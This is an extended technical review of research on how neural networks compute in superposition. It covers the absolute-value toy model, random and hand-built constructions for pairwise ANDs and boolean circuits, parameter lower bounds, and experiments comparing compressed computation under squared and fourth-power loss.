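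Elhage and colleagues warn that one can't tell from the losses how much sharing neurons improves the network, because the networks that share more neurons are the ones with sparser data, which is a different task. A network that always outputs zero has an average squared error of p/3 per feature at density p. Its loss therefore falls a hundredfold, from about 0.033 to 0.00033, when the density drops from 0.1 to 0.001, although it has learned nothing in either case.

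A comparison at a fixed density would avoid this problem. The natural baseline is a network that computes the 20 most important absolute values exactly and outputs a constant for the other 80. With importances of 0.8ⁱ, the first 20 features carry almost 99% of the total importance, so this baseline removes almost 99% of the loss of a network that outputs only constants. The experiment gives clear evidence that neurons share features, but sharing could remove at most the remaining 1% or so of that loss. Features of equal importance would have made a stronger test, because the baseline would then remove only a fifth of the loss.

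### Asymmetric superposition

Elhage and colleagues examined the weights of one network with only a little superposition to find out how the shared neurons work. Most of its neurons computed absolute values in the ordinary way. The other four formed two pairs with the same arrangement. In each pair, one neuron served two features with unequal weights, and the other inhibited one of those features.

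Suppose one neuron has to compute the positive side of x₁ and the negative side of x₂. With equal weights, it computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and passes the result unchanged to both outputs. It then can't distinguish x₁ = 1 from x₂ = −1, and both outputs are 1 in either case. The network that Elhage and colleagues studied used unequal weights, for which they give the example of 2 and −1/2 on the way in, with 1/2 and 2 on the way out:

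h = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂/2), output 1 receives h/2, output 2 receives 2h

| Active feature | Equal weights: output 1, output 2 | Unequal weights: h | Unequal weights: output 1, output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1, **4** |
| x₂ = −1 | 1, 1 | 1/2 | **1/4**, 1 |

Each feature still produces the correct value in its own output, but the interference is now unequal. Feature 2 causes a false signal of 1/4 in output 1, while feature 1 causes a false signal of 4 in output 2. The product of the two false signals is 1 with either set of weights, so unequal weights can move interference from one output to the other but can't remove it. On its own, this would raise the total squared error from 2 to about 16.

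The inhibiting neuron makes this arrangement worthwhile by cancelling the larger false signal. It is active when x₁ is positive and has a large negative weight to output 2. If it contributes −5 when x₁ = 1, output 2 receives 4 − 5 = −1, which the output ReLU turns into the correct value of 0, so only the false signal of 1/4 remains.

An inhibiting neuron saves nothing if inhibition is its only job, because the network could instead use the two neurons to compute the two sides separately. It has to do other work as well. In a simple example with made-up weights, it also computes the positive side of a third feature:

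h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂/2), h₂ = ReLU(x₁/2 + 2x₃)

Output 1 receives h₁/2, output 2 receives 2h₁ − 10h₂, and output 3 receives h₂/2.

| Active feature | h₁ | h₂ | Output 1 | Output 2 before its ReLU | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| x₂ = −1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₃ = 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −20 | 0 | 1 |

Two neurons now compute one side of each of three absolute values. The squared errors over these three inputs add up to 1/8. If each neuron handled only one feature, the network would have to leave out the third, which would give an error of 1.

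The arrangement fails when several features are active at once. If x₂ = −1 and x₃ = 1, output 2 receives 1 − 20 = −19 and is 0 instead of 1. It is also 0 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. Because these errors affect feature 2, it makes sense to use an unimportant feature in this position, and such combinations are rare in sparse data. Antipodal pairs in the autoencoder involve the same tradeoff.

Elhage and colleagues did not explain every weight in the network. They thought the unexplained weights acted as small biases that applied only under certain conditions.

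The inhibition can mislead a researcher who traces how a network computes a feature. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) studied images that strongly excite and strongly inhibit the same feature, to learn how an image classifier keeps, say, a banana detector from responding to a duck's bill. Their method measures how much each neuron in an earlier layer pushes the feature up or down. In the example above, x₁ = 1 pushes output 2 up by 4 and down by 5. x₁ has nothing to do with feature 2, and the network is only cancelling its own interference, but the two pushes look like evidence for and against feature 2. Hamblin and colleagues used the absolute-value model to test whether superposition can produce such misleading cases, and they warn that interference leaves the same pattern as the images they were looking for.

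### What the new design kept

The design answers one objection to the autoencoder, because the network must compute something that no linear function of its input can produce. The 40 hidden ReLUs do part of this computation, even when each is used for several features. Several other choices from the autoencoder setup remain unchanged.

The output ReLU matters most. Absolute values are never negative, so it can remove negative interference without changing correct outputs, just as it does in the autoencoder. The asymmetric arrangement depends on this. Without the output ReLU, output 2 in the three-feature example would be −20 when x₃ = 1, which is far worse than ignoring a feature. The network has only 40 hidden neurons for 100 features, but it still removes interference in an output layer with one ReLU per feature.

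The squared error and the declining importances also stayed the same. A related experiment suggests that combining squared error with an output ReLU affects whether a network shares neurons between features. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, a network without an output ReLU had to compute ReLU(xᵢ) for 100 features with 50 neurons, and under squared error it handled half the features and ignored the rest. The two experiments also differ in their targets and importances, so the comparison can't show that the output ReLU led the absolute-value network to share neurons, but it makes this reasonable to suspect.

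Each feature still has its own input coordinate and its own output coordinate. Elhage and colleagues conclude that networks can compute "even on data that is represented in superposition". That is true of the hidden layer, where features share neurons, but the first weight matrix reads features that do not overlap. In a deep network, a layer would often have to read features that an earlier layer had compressed, so interference would enter before the computation starts.

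### Is the absolute value a typical task?

Elhage and colleagues asked whether the absolute value was "representative of computation in superposition generally, or idiosyncratic". It may be unusual because the network never has to combine features, since each output depends on a single input, and because any effect of one feature on another's output is an error. In a task like detecting that two features are present together, the network must respond to some combinations and not to others.

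The other reason is that the cost of two neurons per feature comes partly from the architecture. In a transformer, a layer adds its output to the vector it received, so the original value remains available. With a connection like that,

|x| = x + 2 ReLU(−x)

and one neuron per feature is enough. Forty neurons could then compute 40 absolute values exactly without any superposition.

Later researchers disagree about how much the experiment shows. Shi and colleagues include it among the trained examples of computation in superposition, but say that it establishes the mechanism only in the network that Elhage and colleagues inspected. They say it leaves open how the required number of neurons grows with the functions to be computed, whether the outputs can stay compressed so that further layers can use them, and which training objectives lead to such solutions. *Compressed Computation under L⁴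 Loss* claims that until very recently there were no toy models in which computation in superposition arose through training rather than by hand design, which excludes the absolute-value network.

The inclusive view seems closer to right, since training did find shared neurons that approximate a nonlinear function, and the team traced how some of them work. But the evidence comes mostly from the weights. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) argues that a claim of computation in superposition should specify which kind of error it concerns, because a layer can have a tiny average error and still fail on most inputs. It adds that having far fewer neurons than features does not by itself identify the mechanism. Elhage and colleagues did examine more than the number of neurons, but they said only that the trained solutions "usefully approximate" the absolute values, and they gave no bound on the error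 for each feature. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* later made such a bound the goal, for a task that combines features in pairs. In one version of that task, the input features are already in superposition.

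## What changed when the network had to compute boolean circuits?

The absolute-value network never has to combine features. Hänni and colleagues chose a task that consists entirely of combining them. The universal AND task, or U-AND, starts from m boolean inputs, each either 1 or 0, and asks for the AND of every pair, which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 pairs. The inputs are sparse in a strict sense, because at most s of them can be 1 at the same time. (Here m counts the features and d counts the neurons, whereas m was the number of hidden dimensions in the autoencoders.)

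A single ReLU neuron can compute one AND exactly:

x₁ AND x₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The naive solution therefore uses one neuron per pair, or 499,500 neurons for 1,000 inputs, and involves no superposition.

Hänni and colleagues wanted a much narrower layer. They specified the weights instead of training them, and proved a bound on the error. Their standard was ε-linear representation, which requires that for each pair, some linear function of the neurons gives the AND with an error below ε on every allowed input.

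### Sharing neurons between pairs

In this construction, each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs, connecting to each input with probability p and weight 1. Each neuron also has a bias of −1, so it is active whenever at least two of its inputs are 1. To read the AND of inputs A and B, one averages only the neurons that receive both.

The number of neurons that read the same inputs determines the errors. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 20,000 neurons, and each neuron reads each input with probability p = 0.05. On average, 50 neurons read both A and B, 2.5 of those also read a given third input C, and only about 0.125 also read both C and a fourth input D.

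| Active inputs | What the 50 neurons for A and B do | Average readout | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | All have the value 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B and C | All have the value 1, except that the 2.5 that read C have the value 2 | 1.05 | 1 |
| A and C | Only the 2.5 that read C are active | 0.05 | 0 |
| C and D | Only the 0.125 that read both C and D are active | 0.0025 | 0 |

All the errors are positive, because the other inputs can only raise a neuron's value. If neither A nor B is active, a neuron adds to the error only when at least two other inputs in its subset are active, so the error is of order p². If A or B is active, one other input is enough, and each additional active input adds about p to the readout. The example therefore works only when at most a handful of inputs are active.

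A wider layer reduces these errors. Two inputs share p²d neurons on average, so if d grows fourfold, p can fall by half and each pair will still share 50 neurons. The chance that a given shared neuron also reads C then falls by half, so the typical error is proportional to 1/√d.

### How small does the error have to be?

A bound on the error in computing AND means little unless it is well below 1/4, because an affine function of the inputs has an error of only 1/4 without using any neurons. The function (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1/4 gives 3/4 when both inputs are 1, 1/4 when only one is, and −1/4 when neither is, so it is always off by exactly 1/4.

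No affine function does better. Its values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) must add up to the same total as its values at (0, 1) and (1, 0), but the correct answers have totals of 1 and 0. The four errors must account for that difference of 1, so at least one is 1/4 or more. For exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1, the two totals differ by 2. The best affine function is off by 1/2, which is no better than always answering 1/2.

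In the example with 20,000 neurons, the average errors are far below 1/4, but the definition requires a small error on every allowed input. There are about 500 million ways to choose a pair and a third input. In roughly a thousand of them, more than a quarter of the pair's neurons also read the third input by chance, so the construction does worse than the affine function under this definition. If the layer has 40,000 neurons and p stays at 0.05, each pair has about 100 neurons, and probably no combination exceeds a quarter.

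The chance of a bad overlap falls exponentially with the number of neurons per pair, while the number of combinations grows only as a power of m, so a modest number of neurons per pair can prevent bad overlaps in all the combinations at once. In the proof, p is log² m/√d, which gives each pair about log⁴ m neurons, and the layer needs on the order of log⁸ m/ε² neurons. For fixed s and ε, the width therefore grows only as a power of log m, whereas the naive solution needs about m²/2 neurons.

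That comparison holds for very large m. Taken literally, with a constant factor of 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a lower neuron count than the naive solution only above about 400,000 inputs. The proof is surely wasteful, as the example with 40,000 neurons suggests, but the theorem does not establish a saving at the scale of the 2022 toy models.

### Random weights already compute the ANDs

Hänni and colleagues also showed that the subsets are unnecessary. A layer with random Gaussian weights and no bias, like an untrained network, ε-linearly represents every pairwise AND with high probability. The layer again needs a width of about 1/ε² times a power of log m.

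The readout for A and B adds the activities of neurons whose weights from A and B have the same sign, and subtracts the activities of neurons whose weights have opposite signs. Suppose B is inactive. Reversing the sign of a neuron's weight from B then doesn't change the neuron's activity, but it does change whether the readout adds or subtracts that activity. Both signs are equally likely, so the readout is zero on average.

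If A and B are both active, weights with the same sign reinforce each other and weights with opposite signs partly cancel. When the weights have variance 1 and no other input is active, the average activity is 0.80 in neurons whose two weights have the same sign and 0.33 in neurons whose weights have opposite signs. The readout scales this difference to 1. More active inputs add noise and shrink the difference, so the result again depends on sparsity.

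They offer this theorem as evidence that real networks could plausibly learn to use many ANDs, since the first layer would hardly have to learn anything. It also shows that U-AND is less demanding than it looks. A random layer mixes its inputs nonlinearly and happens to leave every AND readable, so only the readout has to select which ANDs matter. *Compressed Computation* (2025) examines a network that trains on the task instead.

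### Inputs that are already in superposition

So far, each input has had its own coordinate, as in the absolute-value network. To model layers deeper in a network, Hänni and colleagues instead represent the m features as nearly orthogonal directions in a d-dimensional space, where d is smaller than m. A neuron's weight vector can be the sum of the directions of the features in its subset, so the neuron can still compute the sum of those features, plus some interference. They prove that a layer of width about √m/ε² is enough, up to powers of log m.

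The theorem only claims that some choice of directions works, and being free to choose them makes the problem much easier. Each feature's direction can be 1 on the neurons that should read it and 0 on the rest. The input vector then already contains the sum that each neuron needs, and a bias of −1 and a ReLU complete the construction for separate inputs with no additional error. Two such directions overlap very little, because two features share few neurons. A corollary in the same paper is consistent with this argument, since it allows the number of features to be any fixed power of d, far more than the d² that a width of √m implies.

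Random Gaussian weights work even when the feature directions are fixed in advance, provided the directions are nearly orthogonal and all inputs have about the same length. Two extra layers can equalise the lengths. Every neuron in the randomly weighted layer responds to all the active features, so it doesn't have to exclude interference from any of them.

Another way to compute with superposed inputs is to keep one neuron per AND and compress only the inputs. *The Ball and the Box* calculates how many dimensions this takes when k of m features are active, their directions are random, and each neuron is a threshold unit, which outputs 1 if a weighted sum exceeds a limit. With a limit of 3/2, midway between one active input and two, about 8k log m input dimensions are enough for all the outputs to be correct with high probability, when m is so large that log k is negligible beside log m. With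 the best limit, about 2k log m dimensions are enough.

If the average number of wrong outputs must instead approach zero, both figures double, because every feature takes part in many ANDs. An unusually high false signal from one feature is rare, but it can make many outputs wrong at once, which raises the average even though nearly all inputs cause no errors. So the inputs can be highly compressed, and the hard part is avoiding a separate neuron for every output.

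### Correcting errors between layers

A single layer of ANDs can't compute much, so a network running a long boolean calculation has to feed the results of one layer into the next. Errors can then grow exponentially with depth. Hänni and colleagues deal with this by inserting a layer after each layer of ANDs that reduces the errors in the features.

The correction layer reads every feature and writes it to a new random set of about √d neurons, as +1 on some and −1 on others. (This ignores the dependence on s.) Without noise, each neuron would then hold a whole number, usually 0, 1 or −1. The layer rounds the actual value with a staircase function that is made of ReLUs. One step of the staircase is

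3 × [ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)]

which is 0 for x below 1/3 and 1 for x above 2/3. Several such steps cover the whole numbers from −2 to 2. As long as the noise in a neuron is below 1/3, rounding removes it completely.

The new code has some interference of its own, because features share neurons and rounding gives the wrong result when three or more active features share one. But these new errors do not depend on the incoming errors, so the correction stops errors from accumulating.

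The limit on this method comes from the number of features that each neuron reads. If each of m features goes to about √d of the d neurons, each neuron reads about m/√d features. Nearly all of them are inactive, but each still contributes a false signal of about 1/√d with a random sign. Random errors add up in proportion to the square root of their number, so the total is about

√(m/√d) × 1/√d = √(m/d^1.5)

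Rounding works only if this is small, so the number of features m can be at most about d^1.5, where d is the layer's width. This means the layer must be at least about m^(2/3) neurons wide. Ignoring logarithmic factors, 10,000 neurons allow up to about a million features.

A deep network needs correction layers of width m^(2/3), which is why the paper's abstract gives that figure instead of the √m in the theorem about one layer. The abstract also gives m^(2/3) for U-AND when the inputs are in superposition. That seems right for the construction with random subsets, if the features have random directions. Its neurons also read about m/√d features each, so the same noise estimate applies. At a width of √m, the noise would grow as about m^(1/8), so the narrower layer seems to need feature directions that suit its weights, or different weights.

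A second problem is that U-AND produces far more outputs than inputs. Two layers in a row would turn m features into about m²/2 and then into about m⁴/8. A deep circuit needs only some of these, so the construction for circuits computes the ANDs of about m selected pairs per layer. It gives each selected pair its own random set of neurons and connects both inputs to that set. Inputs that belong to very many pairs would cause too much interference, so the proof splits the pairs into more evenly balanced groups.

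ANDs are enough to build the other gates. For boolean inputs, x₁ OR x₂ equals x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ AND x₂), and x₁ XOR x₂ equals x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ AND x₂), so a linear readout can provide both. A network that alternates AND layers with correction layers can imitate a boolean circuit with L layers of m gates, provided at most s gates are active in any layer. The network has depth 2L and width about m^(2/3)s², up to logarithmic factors, and L can grow as a power of m. The limit on active gates rules out ordinary uses of NOT, because the negation of a sparse feature is active on most inputs and a layer with many negations would exceed the limit.

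One layer can be enough for shallow circuits. A neuron with a bias of −(n − 1) is active only if at least n inputs in its subset are 1, so a layer with suitable subsets can compute ANDs of n inputs. Any circuit of depth L with two-input gates is a linear combination of ANDs of up to 2^L inputs. This maximum doubles with each layer of the circuit, so the required width soon becomes impractical.

### How the design differs from the 2022 models

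The table compares the design with the two networks that Elhage and colleagues trained.

| | Autoencoder | Absolute-value network | Boolean circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | The input | Absolute value of each input | ANDs of pairs, or a whole circuit |
| Readout | Linear map and one ReLU per feature | Linear map and one ReLU per output | Linear map |
| Measure of error | Average squared error | Average squared error | Largest error on the allowed inputs |
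| Importance of features | Equal or declining | Declining | Equal |
| Inputs | Separate | Separate | Separate or in superposition |
| Weights | Trained | Trained | Random or designed by hand |

The linear readout makes the largest difference. The boolean network has no ReLU on its outputs to remove negative interference, so it has to keep interference of both signs small. But the next layer can use the results directly. A neuron that depends on some combination of ANDs can fold their readouts into its own input weights, so the network never needs a separate output for each of the m²/2 results. This is not always possible when features are stored in antipodal pairs.

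Giving every output equal importance makes the task harder. In the absolute-value experiment, a network could ignore most of the outputs with little increase in its loss. A bound on the largest error prevents this, since an output that the network ignores has an error of 1 whenever its correct value is 1.

The theorems still depend on strong assumptions, including that features are boolean and sparse. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that features with several values or continuous values may be common in real networks, and they consider it an open question whether a significant share of real features is sparse. The sparsity assumption would be hard to remove from the proofs. Without it, according to Adler and Shavit, computing an arbitrary selection of ANDs in one layer with only slightly fewer neurons than outputs would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture. That conjecture is a standard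 assumption in complexity theory about how hard it is to find two boolean vectors that have no 1 in the same position.

The results are also asymptotic, so they describe what happens as m and d become very large. With 100 inputs and 100 neurons, the formula for the probability p gives about 2.1, which is too large to be a probability. If the layer has as many neurons as inputs, p falls below 1 only above about 5,500 inputs and below 0.1 only at about 6 million. Smaller networks might still compute ANDs in superposition with other weights, but these proofs don't show it. They also don't show that gradient descent would find the correction layers, which need carefully placed steps.

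### How many ANDs can a layer compute?

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a lower bound on the size of the network by counting the possible tasks. Suppose a network has to compute the ANDs of m′ pairs of inputs, and its parameters determine which pairs. Each selection of pairs requires a different setting of the parameters, so the parameters need enough bits to distinguish all the possible selections.

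For example, there are 499,500 possible pairs of 1,000 inputs. Choosing one pair takes almost 19 bits, so choosing 1,000 of them in order takes about 18,900 bits. If each parameter stores 4 bits, the network needs more than 4,700 parameters. A single square matrix with that many parameters has 69 rows and 69 columns, so a layer with fewer than 69 neurons could not compute every such selection.

In general, m′ ANDs require on the order of m′ log m′ bits. If the network consists of a fixed number of n × n matrices and each parameter has a fixed number of bits, it needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. The result holds for any activation function, even if at most two inputs are active at a time. It also holds if the network is wrong on a limited fraction of inputs, as long as enough of the possible tasks differ from one another on more than twice that fraction of inputs. The bound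 is weaker if the network may produce its outputs in any order.

A network with n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features of this kind, far fewer than the exponential number it may be able to store.

The U-AND layer of polylogarithmic width does not break this limit, because U-AND is a single fixed task with no selection to describe. Selecting m′ particular ANDs is done in the readout weights, and there are at least m′ of those, so the bound on parameters still holds. The bound on neurons assumes square matrices, but the matrices that connect a narrow hidden layer to many separate inputs and outputs are far from square. Adler and Shavit likewise note that an early version of the construction, which keeps its inputs and outputs out of superposition, outperforms their bound on neurons.

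They also describe a network that comes close to the limit, computing any selection of m′ ANDs with on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons and a fixed number of layers. The inputs, neurons and outputs are all in superposition, and the results are exact if at most two inputs are active. Allowing v active inputs multiplies the number of neurons needed by about v2ᵛ log m, which grows exponentially with v.

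Adler and Shavit's network can be narrower than m^(2/3) because it uses sparser codes. In the correction layer of Hänni and colleagues, each feature occupies about √d neurons, so almost every inactive feature contributes a little noise. Adler and Shavit write each feature to only about log m neurons, so most pairs of features share no neurons and don't interfere. The occasional overlaps produce noise of about m log² m/n² in each neuron, which is small enough for a threshold to remove once n is well above √m log m.

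The arrangement of neurons also depends on how many outputs each input affects, which Adler and Shavit call feature influence. If an input affects few outputs, it works well to give each output its own small set of neurons, which they call an output channel, and send both of the output's inputs there, much like the selected pairs in the deep construction above. An input that affects many outputs would need too many output channels, so it gets one reusable random code, and the overlaps between such codes compute the ANDs. U-AND's random subsets use this second method. The full algorithm sorts the ANDs by the influence of their inputs, dividing them at m′^(1/4) outputs, and needs extra care when an AND combines an input of each type.

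In practice, the difference between the two constructions may be small. For a million ANDs, m′^(2/3) is 10,000 and √m′ log m′ is about 14,000, though these figures omit constant factors and the additional logarithms in the first result. The √m′ log m′ construction is narrower only for larger numbers of ANDs.

### From gates to small networks

Bushnaq and Mendel extended the idea from AND gates to arbitrary computations in *Circuits in Superposition* (2024), a post from Apollo Research. They asked how many small networks can fit into a large one if only a few are active on any input. Suppose there are T small networks with n parameters each, and at most k are active at once. According to their calculation, the large network needs about kTn parameters, up to logarithmic factors.

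The number of small networks that fit therefore depends on how many parameters the large network has, rather than how many neurons. Suppose each small network has 10 neurons per layer and passes 10 numbers between layers, and the large network has 1,000 of each. Without sharing, 100 small networks fit. If two are active at a time, the formula gives about 5,000, again ignoring the logarithmic factors.

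The method resembles the one for ANDs. Each small network's activations are stored in a random subspace of the large network's activation space, and each small network's neuron is represented by several neurons in the large one. Averaging over these copies reduces the error when another active network uses one of the same neurons. The larger error arises because the subspaces overlap, so each small network picks up some of the others' signals. The construction therefore requires small networks that tolerate some noise.

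In August 2025, the authors added a note that some of the mathematics was wrong, though they thought the main conclusions still held. In *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025), Linsefors and Bushnaq explain that the original calculation mishandled how errors pass from layer to layer. The original construction doesn't suit a deep network because its errors grow too quickly. The new construction controls the errors, but each small network can use only a small fraction of the large network's neurons. Most of the remaining error comes from signals that leak from active circuits into inactive ones.

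Linsefors expects the restriction to apply to almost any construction that computes in superposition over several layers. The error calculation in the later *Rotations in Superposition* makes a similar assumption, that no two circuits share more than one neuron. *Ping pong computation in superposition* removes the error altogether when exactly one circuit is active, but the method does not directly extend to more active circuits. As with boolean circuits, the difficulty is keeping errors under control over many layers, since a single layer in superposition is fairly easy to build.

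### Two suggestions about real networks

Hänni and colleagues suggest two consequences for people who study trained networks. The first follows from the theorem about random weights. If an untrained layer makes every pairwise AND readable, a linear probe can find a feature that the network never uses. Marks had reported in 2024 that probes on language models could recover the XOR of arbitrary concepts, including pairs that a model would have little reason to combine. A layer that makes two features and their AND readable also makes their XOR readable. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that a network uses a feature, and Hänni and colleagues extend the same caution to features found with sparse autoencoders, a common tool for splitting a model's activity into sparse directions. To show that the network uses a feature, a researcher would have to change the feature and see whether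 later computation changes.

The second suggestion concerns error correction. A layer that rounds its values should not respond to small changes in its input but should respond sharply to larger ones. In 2023, Heimersheim and Mendel found such plateaus in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Moving an activation vector a short distance hardly changed the model's output, while moving it further had a clear effect. Hänni and colleagues call this weak evidence for error correction, which seems fair, because a network could also be insensitive to small changes for reasons unrelated to superposition. Stronger evidence would be that the network removes the specific interference caused by its own overlapping features.

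## Do trained networks compute in superposition on such tasks?

The theorems about boolean circuits show that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent finds them. Researchers have tested this most closely on the compressed-computation model, a toy network with 50 ReLU neurons that has to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. A second team traced the first results, which looked like computation in superposition, to a side effect of the design. Researchers later changed the loss and got a network that probably does compute in superposition.

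### Fifty neurons that beat the baseline

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the model in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) as a test case for a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms. Each feature xᵢ is zero on most inputs and otherwise uniform between −1 and 1. The correct output is xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). As in a transformer, the neurons add their results to a residual stream that already carries the input, so they seem to need to compute only ReLU(xᵢ).

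One neuron can compute ReLU(xᵢ) exactly for one feature, so the naive solution computes 50 of the ReLUs and ignores the other 50. An active feature is positive half the time, and x² averages 1/3 between 0 and 1, so ignoring a feature gives an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active. Only half of the features have this error, so the naive loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

The trained network reached about 0.06. Every feature activated its own output at roughly 70% of full strength, through a combination of several neurons, as one would expect if the network shared its neurons among all 100 ReLUs.

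Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. Braun and colleagues had not given each feature its own coordinate in the residual stream. They gave feature i a fixed random vector eᵢ of length one in 1,000 dimensions, and read the feature's output as the dot product of the stream with eᵢ. These vectors are only nearly perpendicular, so if the neurons add nothing, output i is

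xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (eᵢ·eⱼ) xⱼ

To reach the correct output, the neurons have to add ReLU(xᵢ) and also cancel the interference from the other features. Let M be the matrix with entries −eᵢ·eⱼ off the diagonal and zeros on it. The neurons' own target is then

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

M is called the mixing matrix because it mixes other inputs into each feature's target. Its entries are small, typically about 0.03, but each target contains 99 of them.

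### Removing the mixing matrix

Written this way, the objective has a ReLU term and a mixing term, so an experimenter can change the mixing alone. Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain network with one hidden layer on this target and reproduced the earlier results. A random M also worked, and a random symmetric M matched the earlier results almost exactly. With M = 0, the network no longer beat the naive loss on sparse inputs. As the standard deviation σ of M's entries rose from zero, the loss fell almost linearly until σ was about 0.03, then rose again.

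Braun and colleagues had suggested that the residual connection was needed only to help training. If so, a network that has already found a good solution should keep it when the mixing stops. Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with mixing and then continued training with M = 0. The loss immediately returned to the naive level. In the forum version of *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, they describe it as jumping to that level or above.

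It seems odd that a second task can lower the loss. A rough calculation shows how, for inputs with one active feature and neurons whose input weights are not negative. When the feature is positive, the neurons have to output (I + M)x, and 50 neurons can match this along at most 50 directions in the space of features. If M = 0, all directions count equally and the network misses half of the required output. A symmetric M stretches the required output along about half of the directions and shrinks it along the others. The network can then match the 50 stretched directions and skip the 50 shrunken ones, where there is less to lose. When the feature is negative, the neurons are silent and the network misses Mx entirely. For a random symmetric M, the average loss comes to about

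0.083 × (1 − 17σ + 300σ²)

Mixing lowers the loss by an amount that grows with σ and raises it by an amount that grows with σ², so it helps only when σ is small. The minimum loss is about 0.063, close to that of the trained network. It occurs at σ ≈ 0.028, close to where Bhagat and colleagues saw the loss begin to rise.

The weights fit this account. The neurons' read and write directions lay mostly in the 50-dimensional subspace where M has positive eigenvalues, the stretched directions. Each of those directions involves nearly all the features a little, so it makes sense that every feature got a similar, partial response. Bhagat and colleagues also built a network without training, by factorising M into two matrices, one of them without negative entries, and using these as the weights. This network beat the naive loss for a range of σ, but the trained network did better and had sparser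 weights, so they do not claim to have fully explained the trained network.

Comparing these losses with 0.083 is slightly unfair, because 0.083 is the naive loss without mixing. The comparison at M = 0 doesn't have this problem, and the advantage disappears there.

Dense data also gave misleadingly good results. When each feature was active at least 20% of the time, networks beat the naive loss even without mixing. They computed half of the ReLUs and added a roughly constant offset to the other outputs, which imitates a bias. A hand-built network of this kind did at least as well as the trained ones.

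### Why squared error gave no reason to share neurons

With M = 0, the failure under squared error was close to inevitable. Let A be the 100 × 100 matrix whose column j lists all the outputs when feature j alone is active with value 1. A perfect network would have A = I. The outputs are weighted sums of 50 neurons, so A has rank at most 50. The squared entries of I − A therefore add up to at least 50, as in a linear autoencoder with 50 hidden dimensions. Because the network has no biases, its outputs scale in proportion to a positive input, and the average loss for one active feature is at least 50/600, or about 0.083, the same as the naive loss.

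The ReLUs in the hidden layer don't remove this limit. They determine when a neuron is active, but a linear readout must still produce 100 outputs from 50 numbers. Sharing neurons can at best match the naive solution on these inputs. Small gains, such as the one from the offset, are possible on inputs with several active features.

A commenter on the forum version similarly concluded that squared error over many continuous outputs is a poor way to reward computation in superposition, which does many things at low precision. The commenter proposed more discrete labels, a loss that penalizes outliers more, or a multi-step task whose later steps use many imprecise intermediate results.

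### The same task with a higher exponent

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Francisco Ferreira da Silva and Stefan Heimersheim took up the second proposal. Heimersheim had also worked on the original model and its refutation. The two removed the residual connection, so that the target was exactly ReLU(x), and made each feature active 2% of the time, or two features per input on average. They trained a network with 50 neurons, no biases and a linear readout, using different powers of the error in the loss.

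Under L² loss, the network learned half of the features almost perfectly and ignored the rest, but under L⁴ loss it learned all 100 about equally well. The coefficient of variation of the squared errors for each feature, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean, measures this difference. It is 1 if half of the features have no error and the other half all have the same error. It was 0.999 under L². Under every higher exponent tested (2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8), it was between 0.028 and 0.046 and hardly changed between runs.

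An even spread isn't enough to establish computation in superposition, since the network of Braun and colleagues also treated its features evenly. The loss on a target without mixing is stronger evidence. There, the naive solution has about 28 times the L⁴ loss of the trained network. Adding an offset for the ignored features lowers this to 26 times, and a random network has 56 times the trained network's loss.

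However, these ratios depend on the loss. When a single feature is active and positive, the trained network outputs only about 0.81 of its value. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim attribute this to interference, because a weaker response also means weaker false signals in the other outputs. The matrix A has rank 50, so its squared entries add up to at least its squared trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) divided by 50. With 0.81 along the diagonal, the squared false signals must therefore total at least 0.66 for each active feature, a root-mean-square of about 0.08 across the other 99 outputs.

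The table below compares the two solutions when one feature has the value 1. The figures for the shared solution are the lowest possible given its response of 0.81.

| | Naive solution, averaged over features | Shared neurons, response of 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the active feature's output | 0 or 1 | 0.19 |
| Typical false signal in another output | 0 | 0.08 |
| Sum of squared errors | 0.50 | 0.69 |
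| Sum of fourth powers | 0.50 | 0.006 |

The network that handles all 100 features has a higher squared error than the one that ignores half of them. So the L⁴ loss changed which kind of error training favored, rather than just helping training find a solution with lower squared error. The L⁴ result is still meaningful, because a later layer could do much more with 100 slightly noisy values than with 50 exact ones and 50 missing ones.

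### The code that training found

The trained weights are simple enough to explain almost completely. Most of the weights from the features to the neurons are around −0.02, and the rest are around 0.34. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the neurons that receive the larger weight from a feature its codeword. Each codeword contains five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. Two codewords share about half a neuron on average, so most pairs share one neuron or none.

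When one feature is positive, its codeword neurons activate and the small negative weights keep the others at zero. When the feature is negative, its codeword neurons correctly stay at zero and the others receive only a weak signal. The readout then recovers the feature from its codeword. If a second active feature interferes with one of the codeword neurons, the other four to six still carry the correct signal, which limits the error.

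The readout is close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights (cosine similarity 0.996). The pseudoinverse is the linear map that comes nearest to undoing those weights. Because the codewords overlap so little, the readout reads each feature from roughly the neurons that encode it.

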